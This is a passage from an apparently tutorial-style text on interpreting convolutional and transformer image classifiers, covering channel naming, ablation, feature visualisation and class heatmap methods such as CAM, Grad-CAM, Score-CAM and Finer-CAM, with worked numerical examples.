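Suppose a channel in the last convolutional layer has one bright cell, over the cat's left ear. The cell depends on a patch 78 pixels wide, which may contain the ear, part of the forehead and some of the wall behind. The channel might detect cat ears, pointed shapes, fur against a plain background, or a dark triangle on something lighter. All of these explanations fit the photograph, but they predict different responses to a fox, a gable roof, or a cat with folded ears.

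The first-edition notebook goes beyond the evidence when it describes one first-layer channel as a "bright green dot" detector, "useful to encode cat eyes". A first-layer channel covers only 3 × 3 pixels at a time, so it can't distinguish a green eye from a bit of leaf. Later layers may use its output to find eyes, but one would have to examine those layers to know.

Some channels have no single correct name. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a channel of the ImageNet classifier InceptionV1, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. The paper rules out a subtle property shared by all three, because the channel responds to eyes and whiskers, to furry legs, and to shiny car fronts. Someone who displayed the channel's activations for a cat photograph would see a bright spot on the face and reasonably call it a cat-face detector, since the picture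 would not show that it also responds to cars.

Researchers call such units polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, uses a strict definition under which a unit must respond strongly to two distinct concepts, and changing its activation must affect the network's behaviour in connection with both.

Olah and colleagues also found a clue to how such units arise. One layer of InceptionV1 has a car detector that responds to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car information over several units that mostly detect dogs. The researchers call this superposition and think it saves units. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two don't appear together. If this is right, mixed channels are a normal result of training and will turn up in other classifiers.

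### Looking at more photographs

The usual next step is to run many photographs through the network and look at those that activate the channel most. This rules out some guesses about what it detects. For example, if the top 20 photographs include roofs and folded napkins, the channel isn't an ear detector.

Cropping each photograph to the part that activates the channel helps show what the channel detects. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that early features in vision transformers often respond to just a few patches of an image, sometimes only one, so the whole image gives little idea of what they detect.

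But the top photographs are a tiny and unusual sample. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off the channels of ResNet-50 one at a time, ran the ImageNet validation images, and recorded how much the result for each image changed. For an average channel, the 15 images with the highest activations accounted for 0.26% of the total change, so nearly all of the channel's effect came from images that a top-15 display leaves out. The top 100 accounted for 1.5%, and the top tenth for 31%. The top 15 are only 0.03% of the set, so each still has almost nine times the effect of an average image.

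Images that activate a channel less strongly can show something different from its top images. Channel 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and at lower activations to dog-like animals. A user who had seen only the top images would call it a snow detector and might be puzzled when it responded to a husky on a lawn.

Oikarinen and Weng suggest describing a channel as a weighted sum of concepts, such as one that begins 2.8 × snowmobile + 2.6 × ski + 2.0 × sled. They test each description by using it to predict the channel's activations on new images. A description that covers only the strongest activations will predict the rest badly.

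*DUNE* (2026) presents another way to separate a channel's meanings. It collects the image regions that activate the channel most strongly and assumes that the different concepts will appear among them. This should work for the cat-and-car unit if all its meanings produce strong responses. For channel 136, the collection would have to be large enough to include the weaker responses to dogs.

A channel can miss the thing it is named after, or respond to other things, even if its highest activations are all for that thing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show dogs, and a channel's 15 highest activations are all for dogs. A threshold just below those 15 would miss the other 85 dog photographs. A lower threshold might include 80 of the 100 dog photographs but also 200 without dogs, so most of the photographs above it would not show a dog.

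*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) applies this kind of check to AlexNet and to units that researchers had called object detectors in two other networks. The most selective units in AlexNet missed many examples of their object, gave many false alarms, or both. The units from the other networks had the same faults.

This seems to contradict Bau and colleagues, who found many object detectors, but the disagreement is partly about what counts as a detector. Their best-documented example is unit 150 of the scene classifier. The network had never received a label for aeroplanes, yet a threshold on this unit separates ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the rest with 85.6% balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on aeroplanes and on everything else), which is impressive for a single unit. However, only 100 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images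 belong to those classes. If the success rate were 85.6% for both groups, the unit would pick out about 86 aeroplanes along with some 7,200 other images. The unit therefore carries information about aeroplanes, but a bright response is weak evidence that the picture contains one.

### Looking for counterexamples

Photographs that could prove a channel's name wrong are a better test than more photographs that fit the name. For a supposed cat-ear detector, these would include cats with hidden ears, ears on other animals, and pointed objects that aren't ears.

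Generative models can now edit a single object out of a photograph. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to name the units of image networks, and checks the names by removing the named object from photographs that activated the unit. Removing a volcano in one case and a steam train in another reduced the activations almost to zero. This is much stronger evidence for a name than a bright spot over the volcano on an activation map. But it doesn't show what else the unit responds to, and an edit that removes a volcano may also remove the smoke and the dark slopes.

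Olah and colleagues gave unusually thorough evidence that a family of units in InceptionV1 detects curves. They looked at photographs that activated the units strongly and moderately, and tested the units on artificial curves with different angles and backgrounds. When they rotated a photograph, one unit's response fell as the response of the unit for the next angle rose. They also read the weights leading into the units, checked which later units used their output, and hand-wrote curve-detecting weights that behaved much like the originals. They still allowed that something rare might also activate the units.

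Few people will do this for a channel in their own pet classifier, but some of it is quick. Rotating a photograph of a cat, or pasting its ear onto a plain background, takes a minute and can rule out several explanations.

### Removing the channel

A channel may detect ears reliably and still have almost no influence on the classifier's output. To test this influence, one can set only that channel's activations to zero and see how the output changes.

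In the last convolutional layer of the textbook's network, the effect is easy to calculate, because the network averages each map and multiplies the average by a weight. Suppose the ear channel has an activation of 9.8 in one of its 49 cells and zero in the others. Its average is 0.2. With a weight of 0.05, it adds 0.01 to the score. If the score was 2, removing the channel lowers the probability from 88.1% to 88.0%. On the grid, the same channel could be among the most striking. (Class heatmaps use weights of this kind to decide how much each map should count.)

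For earlier layers, there is no such shortcut, and one has to run the rest of the network again. Bau and colleagues removed channels from the scene classifier, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, and tested how well it could still tell ski resorts from all other scenes. The intact network scored 81.4% on this task, where guessing gives 50%. The four channels whose removal did the most damage detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four of the layer's 512 channels lowered accuracy to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important channels lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

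They also tried the reverse, keeping only the 20 most important channels. The network still scored 77.7% on ski resorts but became nearly useless for everything else. They ranked the channels on the training images and measured accuracy on separate ones, so they weren't just picking channels that happened to matter for the test photographs.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing a single unit seldom changes overall accuracy much but can seriously reduce accuracy on a few classes. Someone testing an ear channel should therefore measure accuracy separately for cats, dogs, and perhaps cats with visible ears, instead of relying on overall accuracy.

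Removing a channel by setting its output to zero is an imperfect test of what the network uses. If two channels both detect ears, removing one may change nothing because the other is enough, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the network ignores ears. Zero can also be an abnormal value for a channel that is usually active, so some of the damage may come from giving later layers an input unlike anything in training. The test also measures the channel as a whole, so removing unit 4e:55 would take away its responses to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts together.

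### Synthetic images

The synthetic images that several tools display for each channel come from a technique called feature visualisation. Deep Learning with Python demonstrates it on Xception, a larger network trained on ImageNet. The program starts with a 200 × 200 image of faint random noise and computes the gradient of the channel's average activation with respect to every pixel. It then changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats both steps 30 times. It trims the edges and adjusts the contrast to make the pattern visible.

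For one of Xception's earlier channels, the result is a pattern of horizontal lines. Chollet describes it as somewhat like water or fur, which would be two quite different names for the channel.

Synthesizing images is attractive because it seems to isolate what causes a channel to activate. In photographs, dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so the photographs that activate a channel most can't show which of the two it needs. Everything in a synthetic image is there because it raised the activation, and Olah and colleagues take this as establishing a causal link.

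In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether example images help people predict what activates a channel. They showed participants images that activated a channel of InceptionV1 very strongly or very weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic examples and 92% with ordinary photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs. People with experience of these networks did no better than beginners.

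The set-up favoured high scores because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's range. Photographs may also have had an advantage as examples because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues answer that photographs are the right test images because people want to know how a network handles photographs, which is a fair reply for a pet classifier.

A second experiment, reported in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), tested the claim about causes. The researchers took photographs that strongly activated a channel and made two versions of each, with a square covering a different place. Participants chose which version would activate the channel more. They were right 60% of the time without examples, 67% with synthetic images, and 66% to 67% with the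 alternatives, including ordinary photographs. On this harder task, photographs no longer did better than synthetic images, but synthetic images didn't show the advantage their supporters expected either. Neither is much help in finding the part of a photograph that a channel responds to. Covering the parts one by one and measuring the activation is more reliable.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that someone with full access to a network can alter it so that its synthetic images show unrelated patterns, while it classifies photographs almost exactly as before. An outside auditor therefore can't rely on such images to inspect a network from a supplier who might have something to hide.

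Most people have no reason to suspect tampering, so the researchers also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. They made a synthetic image for each class, such as a type of cat, and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs of the class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In many of those layers, the activations for a synthetic cat were no more similar to those for photographs of cats than to those for photographs of flowers or pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third, where some rise would be expected because the program had optimised the images for the final layer.

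Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on how well a unit's most extreme images can predict its response to other images. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10, and you know which images produce the lowest and highest values. If you guess 5 for every other image, you are never wrong by more than 5. They prove that, without further knowledge of the network, no prediction method based on those two images can guarantee a smaller maximum error. This is a worst-case result, so it is compatible with the 82% that people achieved in the first experiment. Synthetic images often help in practice, but they are not guaranteed to help for a particular channel.

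Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to come up with ideas, confirming those ideas with other methods, and always looking at real photographs. They add that a determined person can manipulate a network's top photographs too. Geirhos, Zimmermann and Brendel worked on all three of these studies, so the studies are less independent than they may look.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a method for making synthetic images that is meant to avoid the problems of two existing approaches. According to the paper, searching a large photograph collection takes a lot of computation and can miss informative images. It also notes that some synthetic images excite a unit without resembling anything natural, and that the hand-made rules researchers add to prevent this can introduce biases.

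### Directions instead of channels

If a network spreads its information about dogs over several channels, it makes sense to look for the right combination of channels. Suppose channel A has an activation of 2 and channel B has 1 wherever there is a dog, while A has 1 and B has 2 wherever there is a car. Each channel responds to both, but 2A − B is 3 for a dog and 0 for a car, and 2B − A is 0 for a dog and 3 for a car. A weighted combination like this is called a direction. A program can calculate it at every position and draw the result like an activation map.

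Doubts about interpreting single channels date back to at least 2013. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites work from that year in which single units of vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have increasingly moved from studying single units to studying directions and the curved shapes that several directions span.

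The right combinations are hard to find. If the same two channels also represent cats, say with an activation of 2 in each, the dog direction 2A − B gives 2 for a cat. Some interference of this kind is unavoidable when there are more concepts than channels. Sparse autoencoders, the add-on networks that Prisma supplies, deal with it by assuming that only a few features are active at once.

*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder at each position of a convolutional layer. For every feature, the program produces a 64 × 64 map, enlarges it to cover the 128 × 128 input image in rainbow colours, and displays the 20 images that activate the feature most. The user sees a coloured overlay and a set of top images, as with a channel, so naming the feature is open to the same mistakes and needs the same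 checks.

A single direction may also be too simple for many concepts. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun group directions into blocks and assume that only a few blocks are active at once. A position within a block can then represent one variety of a concept. They trained blocks of 16 directions on DINOv3, a vision model that learned from images without labels, and found that most concepts used only two to four dimensions. In a video of a wolf, the activations within a block changed smoothly across body parts such as the ears, face, legs and tail. If dogs are represented in a similar way, "ear" may be a region within a larger feature and have no detector of its own.

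A re-examination of the curve detectors in InceptionV1 found that single channels and sparse-autoencoder features each captured fragments of what one block represented as a continuous rotation.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026), the paper behind that work, includes a test on scenes of known brightness, which the researchers made by rendering twelve three-dimensional models while moving an artificial sun around them. The strength of one block followed the true brightness at every height of the sun. This supports the name "brightness" much better than a row of sunny photographs would.

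Fel and colleagues acknowledge some of the method's limits. They call any such tool a hypothesis about how a network organises its activations, and doubt that theirs will suit every case. A tool designed to find blocks will describe the network in blocks, even if the network is organised differently. DINOv3 also has no "dog" score, so these results can't show what a pet classifier relies on. To find that out, a researcher would have to learn the directions from the classifier's own activations, remove one, and see whether the dog score falls.

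## Computing a heatmap for one class

In many classifiers, the final layer calculates each class score by applying a list of weights to the channels. This list is the direction for that class. The network normally calculates the weighted combination once for the whole photograph. Calculating it separately at every position gives a heatmap for the class. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced this method, called CAM.

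### From average pooling to CAM

Let Aₖ(i, j) be the activation of channel k in row i and column j of the last convolutional layer, Z the number of cells in the grid, and wₖ the final layer's weight for channel k and the class "dog". A network with global average pooling calculates the dog score as

S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

plus a constant, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero. The order of the additions doesn't affect the result, so one can add up the channels first and the positions afterwards:

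S = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j), where M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

The grid M is the CAM heatmap, and its average is exactly the dog score. If a cell in a 7 × 7 grid has the value 8, it contributes 8/49, or about 0.16, to the score. (Zhou and colleagues write a sum where most networks use an average, which multiplies every value by the same number.)

This method only works on networks that end with average pooling and a single layer of weights. AlexNet and the VGG networks have several layers after the last convolution that mix all positions together. Zhou and colleagues removed these layers, added a convolution with 1,024 channels, and retrained the networks. The share of ImageNet validation photographs that VGG misclassified rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. For AlexNet it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two more convolutions reduced it to 44.9%. The heatmaps also explain only the altered network, so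 they are of limited use to someone who wants to know about the original.

### A worked example

Suppose the last convolutional layer has two channels, each with a 2 × 2 activation map. The first map has the value 4 at the top left, where the photograph shows a dog. The second has the value 2 at the bottom right, where the photograph shows a cat. All other cells are zero, so the maps' averages are 1 and 0.5. In the table, a slash separates the top row of a grid from the bottom row.

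| Step | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the two channels | 2 and −1 | −1 and 2 |
| Class score | 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 | −1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0 |
| Weighted sum of the maps | 8, 0 / 0, −2 | −4, 0 / 0, 4 |
| After ReLU | 8, 0 / 0, 0 | 0, 0 / 0, 4 |
| After division by the highest value | 1, 0 / 0, 0 | 0, 0 / 0, 1 |

Each finished heatmap has one cell at full strength, and the heatmaps don't show that the dog score is 1.5 and the cat score is 0. If these are the only two classes, softmax gives the dog 82% and the cat 18%.

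Two steps cause this. First, ReLU removes the −4 from the cat map, even though that −4 cancels the +4 in the cat score. Rescaling then removes the difference between a peak of 8 and a peak of 4. The picture for "cat" therefore has a vivid spot even though the evidence for and against the class is equal.

Drawing both maps on a shared scale would make the cat's spot half as bright as the dog's, which is better, but it would still hide the −4. A second colour for negative values would show it. The simplest precaution is to print the class score next to each heatmap.

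### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to rebuild the network. For each channel, the program computes the gradient of the class score y with respect to the activation in every cell and uses the average as the channel's weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The heatmap is then ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ).

In a network that ends with average pooling, this gives the same picture as CAM. Raising one activation by 1 raises the channel's average by 1/Z and the score by wₖ/Z, so the gradient is wₖ/Z in every cell. In the worked example, Z is 4, so the dog weights become 0.5 and −0.25, and the cat weights become −0.25 and 0.5. The maps peak at 2 and 1 instead of 8 and 4, and rescaling removes the difference.

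In other networks, Grad-CAM is an approximation. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so it may not predict the effect of reducing an activation from 4 to zero. When further layers follow the chosen one, the gradient for the same channel can also be positive over the dog and negative over the cat. Averaging replaces both with a single number, so the heatmap can highlight the wrong place. The values in the map also no longer average to the class score, so a cell's value isn't its share of the score.

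Selvaraju and colleagues apply ReLU because negative values are likely to belong to other objects in the photograph. To test this, they drew boxes around the highlighted regions of ImageNet photographs. The error rate was 59.7% with ReLU and 75.0% without it. This result is a good reason to use ReLU for finding objects, but the negative values it removes from the heatmap still affect the class score.

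Reversing the sign of the gradients brings these values back. In the worked example, the top left cell then has the highest value for "cat", correctly showing that the dog lowers the cat score. Selvaraju and colleagues call such maps counterfactual explanations. Removing what they highlight should increase the network's confidence in the class. The usual map and the reversed one together explain a class's score more fully than the usual map alone.

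### From the grid to the finished overlay

*Grad-CAM class activation visualization*, by fchollet (2020), the username of François Chollet, contains Keras code for the whole procedure:

1. Resize the photograph to 299 × 299 pixels and prepare its values in the way the network expects.
2. Run the network, and keep the last convolutional layer's activations along with the class scores.
3. Choose a class. If the user doesn't, the program takes the one with the highest score.
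4. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to every activation in the layer.
5. Average the gradients for each channel.
6. Multiply each activation map by its average gradient, and add the results.
7. Set negative values to zero, and divide by the highest value.
8. Multiply by 255 and replace each number with a colour, from dark blue for the lowest to dark red for the highest.
9. Enlarge the coloured grid to the size of the photograph, multiply its colour values by 0.4, and add them to the photograph.

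The last two steps don't involve the network, but they strongly affect how people read the picture. Zero is dark blue in this palette, so places with no positive evidence still get a tint.

ELI5's *Explaining Keras image classifier predictions with Grad-CAM* shows how coarse the underlying data are. For a 224 × 224 photograph, the MobileNetV2 network's final grid is 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. ELI5 offers different ways to enlarge the grid, including one that draws each cell as a plain block, which looks crude but doesn't suggest false detail.

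### Two photographs of a dog and a cat

The Keras example includes a photograph of a dog and a cat together. The network, Xception, gives "chow" a score of 4.61 and "Egyptian cat" 4.38. These are raw scores because the code removes the softmax step. With softmax, the 0.23 difference would make "chow" only about 1.26 times as probable as "Egyptian cat". The code makes one heatmap for each class and scales each to its own maximum.

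The Grad-CAM paper uses a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. Selvaraju and colleagues made a separate heatmap for each class with the VGG-16 network, and each heatmap covers only the corresponding animal. They contrast these heatmaps with the results of guided backpropagation, a pixel attribution method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Its pictures for "boxer" and "tiger cat" are sharp but almost identical.

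Multiplying the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation values at each pixel produces a combined picture that restricts the fine detail to the highlighted animal. For "tiger cat", the result shows stripes, pointed ears and eyes. Much of this detail comes from guided backpropagation, which barely depends on the class, so it does not necessarily show what the network recognised. In a test using photographs that each contained two kinds of object, 43 online workers correctly identified the class behind a combined picture only 61% of the time, compared with 44% for guided backpropagation alone.

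ELI5 runs the boxer photograph through MobileNetV2. The network labels it "bull mastiff" with a probability of 81.0%, followed by "boxer" at 9.8%, "tabby" at 0.67% and "tiger cat" at 0.48%. The heatmap for "bull mastiff" is highest in the upper part of the grid, over the dog, while the heatmap for "tiger cat" is highest over the cat.

Based on the probabilities, the score for "bull mastiff" is about 5.1 higher than the score for "tiger cat". In the Keras photograph, the gap was 0.23. Both photographs give vivid heatmaps for the dog and the cat. Someone who saw only the four heatmaps couldn't tell which network scored the two animals almost equally and which gave the cat a probability near zero.

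Selvaraju and colleagues also altered the boxer photograph with noise too faint for people to notice, which made VGG-16 label it "airliner" with a probability above 99.99%. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, and that of "tiger cat" fell to about 10⁻¹⁶. The heatmaps for these two classes still highlighted the correct animals. The researchers see this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to such noise, and it does suggest that the last convolutional layer still carried information about where the dog and the cat were. But neither map shows why the network answered "airliner", and someone debugging that mistake would need the airliner map.

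When the dog map covers the dog and the cat map covers the cat, the layer's activations must differ between the two places, and the calculation must weight them differently for the two classes. A plain average of the activation maps can't separate the animals this way. However, the maps don't show whether the network is confident about either animal, or what it responds to within each region, which could be the ears, the fur or the collar. They also don't show whether covering the dog would lower the dog score. The only way to find out is to cover the dog and compute the score again.

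### Choosing the target

A program will draw a heatmap for any class, including absurd ones. ELI5 also includes maps of the boxer photograph for "window screen" and "mud turtle", and both are noisy. It suggests that the network may be weak at recognising window screens, and that the turtle map is noisy because the request is nonsense. These maps are so visible partly because they are rescaled.

The user also has to choose between the raw score and the probability. Selvaraju and colleagues use the raw score. ELI5 takes the network as it is, which usually means probabilities, and it found only slight differences when it removed the softmax step. In principle, though, the two maps answer different questions. The gradient of the probability p of a class is

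∂p/∂A = p × (∂S/∂A − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂Sⱼ/∂A)

where the sum runs over all classes, including the chosen one. The probability map therefore subtracts the evidence for the other classes in proportion to their probabilities. For "bull mastiff" at 81.0%, the other classes share the remaining 19.0%, and "boxer" has just over half of that. So the map partly shows why the network preferred one breed to the other.

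In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found a larger difference with their own method on a photograph that the network labelled as a dog. The map for "tiger cat" highlighted both the cat and the dog when they used raw scores, but only the cat when they used probabilities. They took this as a reason to use probabilities, which do give a clearer picture. But if the dog's fur raises the raw cat score, the map that highlights both animals correctly shows what raised that score.

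### Why this breed and not a similar one

In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) compare heatmaps for similar species. They observe that a classifier's weights for two such species are often nearly the same, so the heatmaps are too. For a photograph of a blue grosbeak, the Grad-CAM maps for the correct species and for the grandala, another blue bird, both cover the body. The blue body raises both scores, so it can't explain why the network chose one bird over the other.

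They replace the class score in Grad-CAM with a difference, y − γd, where d is the score of a similar class and γ sets how much d counts. The weight of each channel is then its weight for the first class minus γ times its weight for the second. The heatmap for the grosbeak highlights the wings, where its colour differs from the grandala's. The method needs no photograph of a grandala because the classifier already has the weights for that class.

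In an invented example with two dog breeds, one channel responds to a broad muzzle and another to a white chest. Each channel has an activation of 1 where its feature appears. The muzzle channel has a weight of 3 for both breeds, while the chest channel has a weight of 1 for "boxer" and −1 for "bull mastiff".

| Place | Ordinary map for "boxer" | Compared with "bull mastiff", γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
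| Muzzle | 3 | 3 − 0.6 × 3 = 1.2 |
| Chest | 1 | 1 − 0.6 × (−1) = 1.6 |

The ordinary map is brightest over the muzzle, which supports both breeds equally, while the comparison map is brightest over the chest. With γ = 1 the muzzle would disappear, and with γ = 0 the result is ordinary Grad-CAM. Subtracting two finished heatmaps doesn't produce the comparison map, because ReLU has already removed their negative values.

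By default, Zhang and colleagues use γ = 0.6 and average the weighted maps from comparisons with the three most similar classes. They tested the method on birds, cars, aircraft and fish. On a set of 525 bird species, they covered the highest-valued 5% of pixels and measured how much more the target species' probability fell than its closest rival's. The difference was 0.192 with Finer-CAM and 0.174 with Grad-CAM. This gain is modest, and the test measures what Finer-CAM is designed to do. On a more common measure, which follows only the target class as more pixels disappear, the two methods scored nearly the same.

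I would expect the idea to carry over to ImageNet's dog breeds, which pose the same problem, but it needs some care.

Zhang and colleagues report that a beach behind one bird faded from the map when the similar species had a similar background, which they present as noise reduction. But if a classifier uses grass as evidence for both boxers and bull mastiffs, the comparison will hide the grass, so it helps to look at the ordinary map as well.

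### Choosing the layer

Tools usually compute the heatmap from the last convolutional layer because its channels respond to relatively complex patterns and it still has a grid of positions. Selvaraju and colleagues compared "tiger cat" heatmaps from different layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 and found that those from earlier layers located the cat less and less well. In a 200-layer network, the heatmaps changed little between most neighbouring layers, but changed more where the layer's output dimensions changed.

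An earlier layer has a finer grid, but its channels respond to edges and textures that dogs and cats share. Whether an edge counts for "dog" depends on where it is and what surrounds it, and one average gradient per channel can't capture this dependence. *Relevance-CAM* (2021) adds that gradients become noisy in intermediate layers. It instead computes its weights by passing the class score back through the network, dividing it among the units in each layer.

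LayerCAM, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, keeps the gradients separate for each position. It multiplies each activation by the gradient in the same cell, after setting negative gradients to zero:

M(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ ReLU(∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)) × Aₖ(i, j))

(HiResCAM also multiplies cell by cell but keeps the negative gradients.) Jiang and colleagues then combine maps from several layers, so that late layers supply the rough location and early layers add detail. But combining layers can also strengthen activations unrelated to the chosen class, according to *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (Sahar, Madni and colleagues, 2026).

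### Choosing the weights

Grad-CAM is still the most widely cited method for weighting the channels. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (Omae and Takahashi, 2025) reports about 31,000 citations for it as of July 2025, compared with 13,400 for CAM, 3,700 for Grad-CAM++, 1,400 for Score-CAM and fewer than 1,000 for each of the other successors it lists.

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) designed *Grad-CAM++* for photographs with several dogs, where Grad-CAM often highlights only some of them. Their illustration has three channels, active in 15, 4 and 2 cells of an 80-cell grid, with an activation and a gradient of 1 in each active cell. Grad-CAM gives the channels weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest object almost disappears. Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients and multiplies each by a coefficient before adding them up. In the form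 that most programs use, the coefficient for a cell with gradient g is

1 / (2 + g × the sum of the channel's activations)

In the illustration, this gives weights of 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50, which are much closer together.

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found that in real networks the second term in the denominator is usually tiny compared with 2. For one photograph in VGG-16, most coefficients were between 0.48 and 0.53, and tests on 10,000 photographs gave similar results. Rescaling cancels a constant coefficient, which leaves Grad-CAM without its negative gradients. In rare cases the denominator comes close to zero and the coefficient becomes huge, with values as extreme as −1.4 million. Lerma and Lucas also show that the derivation of the formula is invalid, because it treats the coefficients as constants although they depend on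 the activations.

Leaving out negative gradients can make the heatmap for one class highlight an object of another. Suppose the dog channel in the worked example also had an activation of 1 over the cat. In the full calculation, the cat's cell in the dog map is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. Without the negative weight it is 2, so the picture for "dog" highlights part of the cat. Lerma and Lucas found that some programs labelled "Grad-CAM" also leave out negative gradients, which is a reason to check the code.

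Other methods, such as Score-CAM, avoid gradients. Score-CAM enlarges each activation map to the size of the photograph, rescales its values to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the photograph by it, leaving only the parts where the channel is active visible. It then runs the network on this masked photograph and sets the channel's weight based on how far the output for the class rises above its value for a blank image. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the channel with the highest Grad-CAM weight was active over an animal's head but raised the output least in this test.

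Score-CAM measures an actual change in the output, which is an advantage over gradients. But it runs the network once per channel, which means 1,280 runs for the last layer of MobileNetV2, and the masked photographs look unlike anything in the training data. The published algorithm also applies a softmax over the channels, which makes every weight positive, so no channel can count against the class.

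Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, instead remove one channel at a time. The more the class score falls, the higher the channel's weight. In the worked example, removing the first channel lowers the dog score from 1.5 to −0.5, a fall of 2, and removing the second raises it to 2. The finished dog map is the same as before because gradients and removal largely agree when only average pooling and one layer of weights follow the channels. The supplement to *Ablation-CAM* reports almost the same performance for the two methods on ResNet-50, which has that design. The extra computation is therefore more likely to be worthwhile in networks such as VGG-16.

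Eigen-CAM (Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) also needs no gradients, and it ignores the class. It arranges the activations as a matrix O, uses singular value decomposition to find the direction V₁ along which they are strongest, and draws O × V₁. In the worked example, the strongest direction is the first channel, so the map shows the dog whichever class is chosen.

Boxes drawn from Eigen-CAM maps of VGG-16 had an error rate of 47.7% on ImageNet, compared with 56.5% for Grad-CAM, even though Eigen-CAM does not use the class. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and a method can find it without using the classifier's answer. Selvaraju and colleagues found something similar when they dropped the signs of the gradients in Grad-CAM. The error rate fell slightly, from 59.7% to 58.2%, although the altered method counts evidence against a class as evidence for it.

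Muhammad and Yeasin consider it a strength that Eigen-CAM still works when the classifier is wrong. In one of their examples, the classifier labels a photograph "dogsled" with a probability of 54%, ahead of "collie" with 13%, and Eigen-CAM highlights the collie. This heatmap is useful for finding the dog, but not for explaining why the network answered "dogsled".

| Method | Weight of a channel | Computation |
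|---|---|---|
| CAM | The final layer's weight | One run; may need a rebuilt network |
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | One run forwards, one backwards |
| Grad-CAM++ | Sum of positive gradients, with coefficients | One run forwards, one backwards |
| LayerCAM | Positive gradient, separately for each cell | One run forwards, one backwards |
| Score-CAM | Output for the photograph masked by the channel's map | One run per channel |
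| Ablation-CAM | Fall in the score without the channel | One partial run per channel |
| Eigen-CAM | Strongest pattern in the layer, whatever the class | One run and a matrix decomposition |

In a newer method, ADAPT-CAM, Sahar and colleagues calculate the settings from each photograph. They object that existing methods use the same settings for every photograph and let weak channels affect the result. ADAPT-CAM gives less weight to channels whose gradients change quickly, because they consider such gradients less reliable, and gradually fades out the channels that contribute least. It also emphasises activations that stand out from their surroundings. They report that it matches or exceeds the results of established methods on ImageNet and a set of flower photographs.

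The worry about unreliable gradients is reasonable, but emphasising local contrast makes a cell's brightness depend on its neighbours as well as on its effect on the class score. The resulting picture is very different from CAM's, where the cells average to the score. Eshghi and colleagues reviewed methods with and without gradients in 2026 and concluded that no single ranking is possible. Methods with gradients are fast but coarse, those without are often slower, and researchers test them in ways that are hard to compare. For a first look at a pet classifier, plain Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer is a sensible default, mainly because its few steps are easy to check.

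### Vision transformers

In a vision transformer, the image patches replace the grid cells, and each position in a patch's list of activations replaces a channel. The Grad-CAM formula stays the same, but the choice of layer has to change. In the standard design, the final layer takes only the class token as input, so the patch activations after the last block of layers don't affect the class score. Their gradients are all zero, and the heatmap is blank. The user has to take the activations from before the last exchange of information between patches. Some transformers instead average the patches and apply one layer of weights, and the CAM derivation holds again for these.

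Transformers also offer a heatmap that seems to need no further calculation. In an attention layer, each patch and the class token collect information from all the others. For each of them, the layer computes attention weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average lists of numbers calculated from the patches. The class token's weights are easy to display as a heatmap, which is easy to read as showing the parts of the photograph that mattered.

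An invented example with three patches shows the problem with this. The last column gives each patch's attention weight multiplied by the effect of its list on the dog score.

| Patch | Attention weight | Effect of its list on the dog score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Cat | 0.1 | −5 | −0.5 |

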